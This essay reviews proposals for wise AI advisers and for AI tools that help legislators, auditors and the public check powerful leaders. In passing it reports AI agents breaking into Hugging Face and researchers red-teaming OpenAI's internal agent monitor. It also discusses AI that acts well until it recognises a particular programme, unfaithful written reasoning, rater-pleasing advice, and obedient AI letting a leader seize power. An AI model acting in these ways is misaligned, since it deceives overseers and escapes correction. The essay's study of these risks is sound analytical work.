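Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They help a person find the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and reject a result that makes no sense. For example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, has a patient whose symptoms she doesn't understand. Trusting her own judgment and trusting whoever knows more are both sensible strategies, but here they conflict. She recognises that a much more junior colleague knows the patient's history better, so she consults the colleague and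 accepts their view. Knowing the limits of her own knowledge is a metacognitive strategy that Johnson and colleagues call intellectual humility.

The head of government also has two rules that conflict: his country must never fall behind its rival, and a machine must never start a war. Even with an accurate estimate of how often sensors fail, he would still have to decide which rule to follow. An adviser with good metacognition could point out the conflict, ask what he knows about how the rival makes decisions, and suggest that he hear from someone who sees the matter from the other side.

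Johnson and colleagues think AI is much weaker at metacognition than at object-level strategies. They cite findings that language models invent answers when they should admit ignorance, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. These findings date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Wise reasoning is difficult to train because developers usually reward a model for its answers, and an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise when a situation calls for, say, humility, and then training it to act humbly. Developers could also train both at once if the model can already plausibly explain its strategies. To test the result, the researchers would adapt the social dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people, changing the details so that models can't repeat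 memorised answers. Human raters would then score the reasoning.

They accept that no test can replace real-world experience, and conclude that society should integrate such systems slowly. This is sensible but will be hard during an AI race, when governments may need the advice most. The University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* (March 2026) was still describing proposals for training and tests.

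Johnson and colleagues' proposals go beyond advice. They suspect that wise reasoning may be needed alongside, or even instead of, aligning AI with human values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be wrong. One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, where a system does not take an action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. An adviser with this bias would only give a warning, but a system that carries out orders would have something close to the moral veto that an obedient AI lacks, and many principals would not want that.

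### Four ways to train a wise adviser

Chris Leong, who won third prize in the competition, is mainly interested in AI that advises people. Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four ways to build such an AI.

| Approach | How it works | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Developers train a separate model to imitate each of several people they consider wise. | They can compare an imitation with what the person really says. | It needs a lot of good data, and the wisest people may refuse to take part. |
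| Direct | Developers train a model on examples of wise answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. | It uses powerful methods that developers already know well. | The model may learn to please the raters. |
| Principled | Researchers work out what wisdom is, and developers build an adviser that follows those principles. | A complete theory would give consistent advice, even in new situations. | Researchers would probably never finish, and a partial theory would have large blind spots. |
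| Scattergun | A model picks relevant principles and anecdotes from a fixed collection. | A fixed collection gives the model less room to manipulate people. | Disconnected sayings don't help people much in applying them. |

Leong's main worry about the direct approach is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise hard for it. Wisdom is especially vulnerable because people disagree about what it is, and it may take years to find out whether advice was wise. People who ask what to aim for also tend to reveal what they already think, which makes it easier for a model to flatter them. Raters could easily reward a model for sounding humble and balanced.

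Leong prefers imitation learning because it is easier to find out whether a person would say something than whether it is wise. Developers can ask the person or, if the person has died, hold back some of their writings from training and see whether the model predicts them. Living advisers can also answer questions the model is unsure about and review places where they seem to contradict themselves. Leong expects people to be less credulous towards several imitations that disagree with one another than towards a single system that its developers call wise.

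These checks can show that an imitation is faithful, but not that the person it imitates is wise. The head of government could commission faithful imitations of five generals who share his opinions. Leong accepts that choosing whom to imitate is subjective, but replies that the direct approach involves the same sort of choice and makes it less obvious. This is fair, but it only shows that both approaches have the problem. Nguyen found the comparison of approaches more valuable than the argument for imitation, and AI Impacts reports that Leong emphasized imitation less after hearing from the judges.

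### The wisdom explosion

Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, suggests that AI companies should aim for a wisdom explosion, in which a system keeps improving its own wisdom, instead of an intelligence explosion. The system could consist of people and AI advisers, in one organisation or several that cooperate, and it would only need to become somewhat wiser than humans.

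Leong begins with reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe. AI capabilities spread because researchers gain from publishing, open-source developers are strong, and espionage is hard to prevent. Attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once. As capabilities spread, the leaders have to race to stay ahead. Racing favours the reckless, who gain resources while responsible people are still working out what to do. Governments adapt too slowly to help.

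He then argues that wisdom would be safer to pursue:

1. It would add less to dangerous capabilities, because an adviser might become wise without a very powerful underlying model. The wisest people don't all have exceptional intellects.
2. Reckless and malicious people are less likely to want wisdom, especially if it means giving up some capability.
3. Reckless people would find it harder to start a wisdom explosion, because they would be part of the system and it needs some wisdom to begin with.
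4. They would be less likely to know what to ask a wise adviser, and might ignore its answers.
5. If they did listen, they might recognise their own foolishness and hand the system over to someone more responsible.
6. Responsible people could use their own advisers to persuade reckless ones honestly.

Leong also thinks a wisdom explosion is possible. Finnveden expects good methods of inquiry to reinforce themselves, and Leong expects the same of wisdom, because a fairly wise person is better at telling good advice from bad. People might not need to be very wise at the start, as long as they are not too ideological to change their minds. If small models are enough, a wisdom explosion could come before an intelligence explosion. Leong admits that OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by doing more computation before it replies, makes this less likely.

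The argument for self-improvement is the weakest part of these preliminary notes. Bad judgment can reinforce itself too, so Leong would need to show that good judgment reliably grows faster than error, but the notes do not show this.

### Would reckless people gain less?

The argument that wisdom is safer than capability relies heavily on the claim that the wrong people will want wisdom less or gain less from it. This is most plausible for careless people. A company rushing to release a model before a competitor does may well see no use for an adviser that keeps asking whether the release is a good idea.

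The claim about malicious people is much less plausible for careful people who want something terrible. A dictator who wants to stay in power for forty years has good reason to want an adviser that helps him avoid large-scale errors. Ron's method of imagining defeat would help a corrupt candidate as much as an honest one. Leong says he assumes, only for simplicity, that responsibility and wisdom go together, but the claim about malicious people depends on that assumption.

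Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence for Leong's side, since people with wise metacognition tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good. But this is a correlation among people, and it may not hold for AI systems. Even if it did, a wise adviser would not necessarily pass its good intentions on to a principal who only wants to know how to win. Johnson and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

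Even if building a wise AI adviser takes wisdom, that requirement also protects people only until someone has built one. Leong argues that capabilities spread through publication, open-source development and espionage, and a wise adviser would be software that could spread in the same ways. A reckless government could copy or buy an adviser that it was unable to train. It might not even need to if Ruthenis is right that any AI capable of long-term planning would become wise anyway, because checking one's own decision rules helps with almost any plan.

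If Leong is right that careless people don't want wise advisers and ignore the ones they have, those advisers can't directly prevent their mistakes. Leong's argument then depends on responsible people persuading careless ones, or on wisdom making up for the resources that responsible people lose by refusing to race. Both are possible, but there is little evidence for either. The claim still gives some reason to think that wisdom is safer to develop than raw capability, mainly because careless people may be slow to adopt it. But slow adoption would also make wise advisers less likely to reach the people who most need them.

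### The case for careful reasoning that people can check

Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024) rejects the premise of the competition in which it won a runner-up prize. He says that defining wisdom as thinking that avoids large-scale errors makes it almost the same as good thinking, and that definition makes him picture generals and central planners. He prefers to define wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition.

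He illustrates this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network has learned from vast numbers of games to pick out promising moves almost instantly. Another part then searches through the ways the game could continue. Delaney compares wisdom to the policy network, which produces a move but no explanation for it. People often make judgments this way too. Someone may find a stranger suspicious without knowing why, and the reasons he gives afterwards may not be the ones that formed his view.

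Delaney argues that the first AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's may have better intuitions than people about important new topics. But people would have no way to check those intuitions, and they might not know whether the systems were aligned. Delaney therefore concludes that it would be safer to build systems that are superhuman at explicit reasoning and always describe that reasoning truthfully. People could check the steps, perhaps with help from narrower AI, and still rely on their own moral intuitions for the final judgment.

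Delaney wants a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher, which would start from moral intuitions that most people share and carefully work out what follows, rather than a "Dalai Lama AI" that gives wise insights nobody can verify. He thinks it may be right to trust AI intuition eventually, when people are very confident in their systems, but not at first.

Manley largely agrees with him. He thinks many qualities people associate with wisdom should not be given to AI, at least at first, and he would want to inspect an AI philosopher's whole chain of reasoning rather than trust its hunches. He also points out that AI can make people wiser without being wise itself. A map of the arguments in philosophy could do this, as could the government system that Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley describe.

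Leong replied to Delaney that his own position was "the exact opposite". He promised a fuller answer and meanwhile referred Delaney to his notes on the wisdom explosion. In those notes, he includes people in the system, so that nobody has to hand a decision to an AI that can't explain itself, and favours smaller models, which may be easier to control. In his comparison of training methods, he adds that developers can test an imitation against the person it imitates. These measures reduce the danger of relying on intuition, but if all the advisers share a hunch they can't justify, people still have to decide whether to believe it.

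Delaney's proposal has its own weakness, because an AI system's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Johnson and colleagues note that AI can make up false explanations for what it does. Delaney allows for this by requiring systems to describe their reasoning truthfully, but developers would first have to achieve that, and it is close to the second property that Barak wants from alignment. Another reader, who agreed with Delaney, therefore said that developers should focus on making written reasoning faithful rather than on improving the thinking that nobody can read inside a single pass through the network.

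Part of the dispute is about the word "wise". An adviser that writes "you have not asked how your rival will respond" is wise by Cotton-Barratt's definition but only smart by Delaney's. A remark like this also requires very little trust, because the head of government can see for himself, once he has read it, that he forgot to ask. So an adviser can point out what people have overlooked without violating Delaney's rule, even if it can't explain how it found the omission.

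Advice about aims is harder to check. Suppose the adviser tells the head of government that he would regret making his country unassailable. It could show him that this aim conflicts with other things he says he wants, and he could check that. But if it simply judges that he is weighing his aims badly, there may be no further steps to check. Delaney would leave that judgment to the head of government, whose moral intuitions may be the source of the problem. Leong would let a wise adviser challenge those intuitions, at the risk that the adviser is wrong or manipulative.

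### Evidence that would favour either side

In practice, whether to insist on an adviser that gives reasons depends on how much accuracy people would lose by doing so, and how well they can check the reasons. Suppose one adviser gives no reasons but is right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and a leader always follows it. Another explains its reasoning and is right on only 70%, but the leader's staff catch half of its mistakes and do the opposite. If the staff never reject good advice, the leader makes the right decision 85% of the time, so the adviser that gives reasons is better. If they also wrongly reject 10% of its good advice, the leader is right only 78% of the time and would do better with the adviser that gives none.

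Researchers could measure these quantities by giving both kinds of adviser decisions with known outcomes, altered so that the systems don't recognise them, and leaving an important consideration out of each briefing. They could then record how often each adviser raises the missing point, how many irrelevant worries it adds, and whether officials who use it make better decisions. They should also put deliberate errors in some of the advice to see whether the officials catch them.

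Leong's case would be stronger if the intuitive advisers did much better and the officials could tell when to trust them, and also if imitations of wise people correctly predicted what those people said about problems that arose after the training. Delaney's case would be stronger if people reliably found errors in written reasoning, and if changing a step in the reasoning changed the answer, which would suggest that the system was using that reasoning. It would also help his case if advisers trained for wisdom won high ratings without improving anyone's decisions.

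Such experiments would be a better test of advice about overlooked facts than of advice about aims, because there is no answer key for what a country should want. Researchers could ask people years later whether they were glad of the advice, but people might be glad only because the adviser had changed what they wanted. Delaney's caution therefore seems right for advice about aims, at least until people have better ways to tell persuasion from insight. There is less reason to wait before using AI advice about overlooked facts and consequences.

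## The case for equipping overseers and the public

Good advice won't stop a head of government who knows that his order endangers other people and accepts the danger. This is a reason to give epistemic tools to the people who can restrain him, such as legislators, judges, auditors, officials, journalists and voters. If the principal runs an AI company, his overseers also include its board. Overseers don't have to decide whether he is mistaken or selfish, because they would want to stop the order either way.

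### From finding out to stopping the order

For overseers to restrain a principal, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody outside his circle detects what he is doing and sees where it could lead.
2. The finding becomes commonly known, so that each overseer knows the others have seen it.
3. The overseers coordinate on a response.
4. They impose a sanction he wants to avoid, such as cutting off the money, striking down the order or removing him.

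AI would probably help most with detection, because it can carefully read far more than human staff have time for. A legislature's defence committee may receive tens of thousands of pages of contracts a year and have a dozen staff to read them. An AI system could read every page and find that three separate purchases for the missile network only make sense if launches won't need an officer's approval.

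Investigators can't yet rely on AI to analyze evidence for them. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

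Once somebody has detected the danger, AI could explain it to a judge, a general and a newspaper reader in terms each of them understands. But if everyone gets a private explanation, nobody knows what the others have read. Creating common knowledge requires a public explanation, such as a report that the whole legislature receives at the same time.

Coordination is difficult even then. Suppose sixty legislators would vote against the network, but each fears being one of only five who do. An AI system could find an amendment that all sixty accept, or collect their promises in confidence and publish them only once there are enough for a majority. It could also draft the sanction, such as a court application or a clause that withholds money. But it can't supply the authority, so even a perfect amendment won't stop the network if the legislature has no control over the defence budget.

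Improving one step therefore achieves less than one might expect. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds half the time once the previous one has succeeded. A dangerous order then leads to a sanction about 6% of the time. If AI raises the chance of detection alone to 90%, the figure is only 11%. A principal who would lose four times as much from the sanction as he gains from the order will go ahead unless the risk of a sanction exceeds 25%. Deterring him would take a 90% chance of success at three of the four steps, which brings the risk to 36%. In practice the steps are less separate, because a shocking finding is also easier to publicise and act on.

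### Access at about the same time

Finnveden's proposal, in an essay for Forethought, is more cautious than giving overseers the tools first. He thinks it would probably be good for many people to get strong epistemic tools quickly. If the tools are powerful enough, he says, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at around the same time, so that they can check one another's new capabilities.

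A government with a year's head start could use its system to predict the opposition's arguments, find gaps in the audit rules, and produce justifications faster than anyone could examine them. Giving the opposition a head start would create a similar problem and make the tools look partisan. Giving both sides access at the same time avoids both problems, and a government is more likely to agree to it because it will be in opposition one day.

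However, the same model is more useful to whoever can run more copies of it. A ministry with its own data centre could run a million copies while an opposition party pays for a few hundred. The party's advantage is that checking an argument is often easier than constructing one, as Shulman said of rival states. The party can also concentrate on the few decisions that matter most.

Overseers also need a way to tell whether a system deserves their trust. In his earlier list of projects, Finnveden points out that how they can tell depends on their own abilities. People without the technical background have to rely on a system's track record or on endorsements from institutions they trust. An organisation that can develop AI itself could check a company's claims by repeating its main experiments, or even a whole training run. He suggests working out which abilities government auditors, opposition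 parties and foreign allies would need, and then urging them to acquire those abilities. On this view, a national audit office needs its own engineers and computing power as well as access to AI systems.

### Five designs for collective epistemics

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) offers the most concrete designs, describing five tools that could help a whole society work out what to trust. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) announced the sketches to a wider audience that February in *Some tools for collective epistemics* and invited people to start building.

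| Tool | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | AI adds short notes of context to misleading material anywhere on the internet, after predicting which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful. | People have to adopt it, and to trust good versions without trusting distorted ones. |
| Rhetoric highlighting | AI marks unsupported claims, selective quotation and misused sources while a person reads or writes. | An hour of reading could cost between one dollar and a few hundred. |
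| Reliability tracking | AI collects a public figure's past statements and scores whether the facts were right, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. | Many claims are vague, and people with bad scores may sue or set up rival ratings. |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Testers publish scores for how well AI systems are calibrated and how far they flatter users or favour their own developer. | Developers may train their systems to do well on the tests alone. |
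| Provenance tracing | AI follows a claim back through its citations to the original data and rates each link. | It is complex, works best at large scale, and can accumulate errors from one link to the next. |

Suppose the defence minister tells the committee that the new sensors give a false alarm once in a hundred years. Provenance tracing might show that the figure comes from a manufacturer's eight-month test, which was too short to establish it. Reliability tracking might show that the minister's last six assurances about new weapons were too optimistic. The committee would then know what to ask him, though neither tool would prove that the network is dangerous.

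Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people are willing to say. In what it calls a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, so lies stand out and are worth investigating, and people usually do best by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that liars face little penalty. Forethought thinks a high-honesty society would more easily notice that it was drifting towards a catastrophe, and that unscrupulous people would find it harder to gain power there by manipulating opinion. The tools might move a society towards honesty by making lies easier to find.

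The tools are most valuable when many people use them, but most people will not seek them out. Forethought's solutions include building them into platforms people already use and designing them for experts who inform everyone else, much as weather satellites improve the forecasts of people who never look at satellite data. The second approach suits overseers well, because a court or an audit office examining a missile programme can easily afford a few hundred dollars for an hour's reading, which is far too much for a voter.

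### AI-written notes on X

People have already tried the first of the five designs on X, the social network. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers propose short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Its algorithm fits a model of roughly this form to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

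If only one side likes a note, the model attributes the good ratings to the last term, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when raters on both sides like the note. The system is therefore meant both to detect misleading claims and to produce public corrections that rival groups accept, so it is a useful test of the first two steps.

Since September 2025, X has accepted notes written by AI. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer and ran it on the live platform for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning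 ones, which is a limitation in a system meant to bridge political divisions.

Only 13% of the AI notes gained helpful status and reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. AI writers could only work on posts that enough users had already flagged, so people wrote first on about two-thirds of the posts that had both kinds of note. Later notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average, but the difference in how many reached helpful status was not statistically significant.

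AI now writes a large share of the Community Notes that the public sees on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so AI seems to be adding coverage more than replacing volunteers. Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. The researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the writer they evaluate, though they have published its software.

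More human involvement does not automatically make the notes better. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that 1.8% of collaborative notes, which go through rounds of revision, reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. But collaborative notes often covered posts that had no other note, and they attracted few raters, which may explain part of the gap.

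Public corrections seem to affect what people share. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes increased the odds that users deleted misleading posts by 103%. But volunteers judge which notes are "helpful", and SpaceXAI trains and tunes its writer to produce notes that volunteers will like, so a popular note could still be wrong. Notes also respond to public statements, so nobody can attach one to a secret order, and losing some reposts is a mild penalty for a head of government.

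### When information has restrained leaders

The best-known evidence that information can restrain leaders comes from Brazil. In 2003 its federal government began to pick municipalities by public lottery, audit how they had spent federal money and give the results to the media. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used this lottery as an experiment in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004. The government published some of the audits before the vote and carried out the others after it. Because the lottery determined the timing, the two groups of mayors should have been about equally corrupt, but only voters in the first group could know the audit results when they voted.

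Publishing the audit results before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or 17%, where auditors had found two violations associated with corruption. The reduction was about 11 points if the municipality had a local radio station. Radio also helped mayors whose audits found no corruption.

The Metaketa I trials were much more discouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) covers seven randomised trials planned in six countries, six of which went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The researchers agreed on their combined analysis before seeing the data, which makes it harder to report only the successes. Shortly before an election, they gave some voters information about how their politicians had performed and compared them with voters who hadn't received it. On average,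 the effect on support for the incumbent was close to zero and not statistically significant, whether the news was better or worse than voters had expected.

In that project's Brazilian trial, described in *Norms versus Action* (2019), Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo gave voters in the state of Pernambuco flyers that reported whether auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. People said in a survey that they would punish an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but voters who learned this about their real mayor did not punish him.

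Several things could explain the difference. A radio report reaches a whole town at once, and listeners know their neighbours may have heard it too. The mayor's opponents can then repeat it throughout the campaign. A flyer mostly informs its recipient, who has no reason to think it will change anyone else's vote. The federal audits also described specific violations, while many of the Metaketa trials gave voters more ordinary facts about performance, and voters may care more about jobs, health care or party loyalty. Finally, Ferraz and Finan found their effect among mayors whose audits turned out badly, and found no clear effect across all audits combined. No experiment has tested any of these explanations separately, but the first fits the difference that radio made in Brazil.

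Courts may do more than voters to reduce corruption. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan studied the Brazilian programme again in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) and found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. They estimate that most of the reduction came from consequences other than losing elections. This suggests giving better tools to auditors and prosecutors before trying to inform every voter.

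Detecting the theft of municipal funds is very different from overseeing an automated missile network, though. An audit examines money already spent, and the mayor loses office months or years later. That may deter the next mayor, but after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no next election. Overseers of dangerous AI would need to discover a problem while they could still stop it.

### Secrecy and the evaluators inside AI companies

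A principal can defeat all this by keeping his plans secret. AI can sometimes infer a secret from public traces such as contracts, job advertisements and electricity use, but it can't examine an order it hasn't seen. Overseers therefore need a right to inspect what isn't public, and AI companies recently began an experiment with this kind of access.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business with it, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other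 significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is considerably better. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have desks, company computers and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

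There is some evidence that METR will use this freedom. Months before it had such access, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may report that OpenAI refused. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run, which OpenAI concedes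 is narrower than what METR had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of them, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they're right, the company has weakened an embedded evaluator's most useful resource, conversation with people who know where the problems are.

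Even limited access can be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is in the fourth step. A bank examiner works for an authority that can fine or restrict the bank, while METR can only publish, and both companies could end the arrangement. Someone else therefore has to impose penalties. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can try, using a company's own admissions about its agents, but the state sued after the incidents had happened.

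Secret government programmes are even harder to oversee. A court or a small legislative committee could send cleared evaluators into a military laboratory, and AI might check a narrow question for them without revealing the rest of the programme. But few people would see the finding, so it could hardly become common knowledge. The court or committee would itself need the power to stop the programme.

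### When the principal controls the tools

A principal may also control the tools that overseers use to check him. The committee's AI system might come from the company that builds the missile network, or run in a data centre that the defence ministry owns. The leader would rarely need to make the system lie, because it would be enough if it didn't flag the network's contracts. He could also use it for persuasion, or benefit from trust lock-in, in which people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust because they adopted it early.

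Community Notes shows both the problem and a partial solution. SpaceXAI runs the system, and its own AI writes more of the successful notes than any other writer. However, volunteers decide which notes appear, the scoring algorithm and its data are public, and Miller and colleagues say that the company's AI has to use the same interface and obey the same quotas as outside writers. Independent researchers can therefore run a competing AI writer and publish the results, as Li and Bakker did. But SpaceXAI still sets the rules. Public data would help people notice an unfair change but wouldn't give them the power to reverse it.

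A legislature could protect itself by using systems from several suppliers and asking each the same questions. It could also use a test from Forethought, in which evaluators keep a scenario the same but swap the organisation or ideology it concerns. If a system calls a risky weapon reckless when the opposition proposes it and prudent when the government does, the legislature has found a bias without seeing inside the model. This test would not catch a system that behaves well until it recognises a particular programme. To rule that out, overseers would need to know how the developer trained the system, which again requires access.

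### When the principal needs nobody's cooperation

Obedient AI can also weaken even well-informed overseers, because many of their sanctions depend on a leader needing engineers, officials and soldiers who could refuse to work for him. When everyone knows that enough others will refuse, even a powerful leader may have to give way. If AI does all of that work and obeys him, the public can detect the danger and agree about it but still have no labor to withhold. In the extreme case, he could use the AI workforce to seize power.

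Formal powers don't automatically solve this. Somebody has to carry out a court order against the missile network, and if the police and the network's operators are AI systems that obey only the head of government, he can ignore the judge. Better epistemic tools would help very little in that case.

Overseers would have more power if they acted earlier. While the head of government is still building the AI workforce, he needs money from the legislature, chips, electricity, and companies willing to train the systems. Legislators could refuse these until the systems meet certain conditions. Barak has suggested one, that AI in government service should put the constitution and other laws above instructions from officials. Legislators could also require the systems to stop work when a court orders it and to give the legislature's auditors a faithful account of what they have done.

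An obedient AI workforce would then strengthen the overseers. A human official may delay complying when a court rules against his superior, but a system that reliably puts the law first would comply at once. A lot depends on whom developers build the AI to obey. Auditors could not use a faithful account of what a system did, for example, if only the head of government could ask for it.

These conditions would still have to hold in practice. The head of government could show the legislature a law-abiding system while secretly training another that obeys only him. Overseers would therefore need to inspect the training, keep track of large computing facilities and be willing to cut off funds if he refused access. AI tools could make all of this easier, and would be most useful while he still depends on people who can refuse him.

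## How tools for better judgment could make things worse

Arel warned that a head of government who gets bad advice from an AI system may be worse off than one who gets none. Without the system, he might have known he was guessing and kept some officers in the chain of command to be safe. The case against the epistemic strategy is that it could make powerful people more confident without making them more accurate, while weakening whoever might have caught their mistakes.

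Much of this case comes from the strategy's own supporters. Forethought considers the most serious risks to be epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth in ways they can't detect, and trust lock-in, which is lasting reliance on a tool that doesn't warrant it. Forethought is also somewhat worried that the best tools will concentrate power and that people who depend on them will forget how to think critically.

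### Advice that satisfies people

Epistemic misalignment arises where developers lack ground truth, an independent way to check whether an answer is right. For example, a developer might train a model to clarify concepts, such as what counts as human control over a weapon. No future event will show whether the model's definition is good, so the developer asks people whether they found it helpful. But people are poor at telling, in the moment, whether an explanation has clarified something or only satisfied them. A cabinet might adopt a definition under which an officer who has two seconds to cancel a launch is "in control", and wrongly believe that it has kept its safeguard.

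Goodhart's law therefore does the most damage in conceptual questions, where developers have little to optimise except people's approval. The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Let a rater's score for an answer be Q + E, where Q is the answer's real quality and E is the rater's error, including any tendency to like answers for the wrong reasons. The developer produces many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, the share of the winning draft's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

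variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of E)

With short-range forecasts, the developer can score each version of a model on hundreds of events, so luck mostly averages out. If the variance of the scoring error E is a quarter of the variance of true quality Q, 80% of the apparent improvement is real. For conceptual answers, the variance of E might be four times that of Q, so only 20% would be real. This share stays the same however many drafts the developer tries, so the gap between how good the advice seems and how good it is grows as he optimises more.

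The advice still improves in this example. It could get worse if whatever pleases people also tends to make answers less accurate, and research on political persuasion provides some evidence of this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of almost 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In one experiment, they trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open-source models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Prompts sometimes made a bigger difference to accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared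 with 78% under other prompts.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people, since a model told to make things up was not significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive methods got the models to make more claims, and accuracy seems to have fallen as a side effect.

Forethought is much less worried about forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. It suggests training language models only on material from before a fixed date, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on later events that aren't in the training data. Forecasts about the distant future are more like philosophy, because the outcomes arrive too late to train on. A forecaster that everyone trusted might also influence the events it predicts. For example, a forecast of war could lead both sides to mobilise. Forethought thinks this problem is a long way off.

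Questions without ground truth may be among the most important. Forethought's example is whether digital minds are conscious. People with a convincing but false theory might hand the universe over to systems that experience nothing, or mistreat systems that can suffer.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

If users could tell when a tool had become persuasive instead of accurate, the change would matter less. The best evidence on whether they can comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind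 of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

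The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

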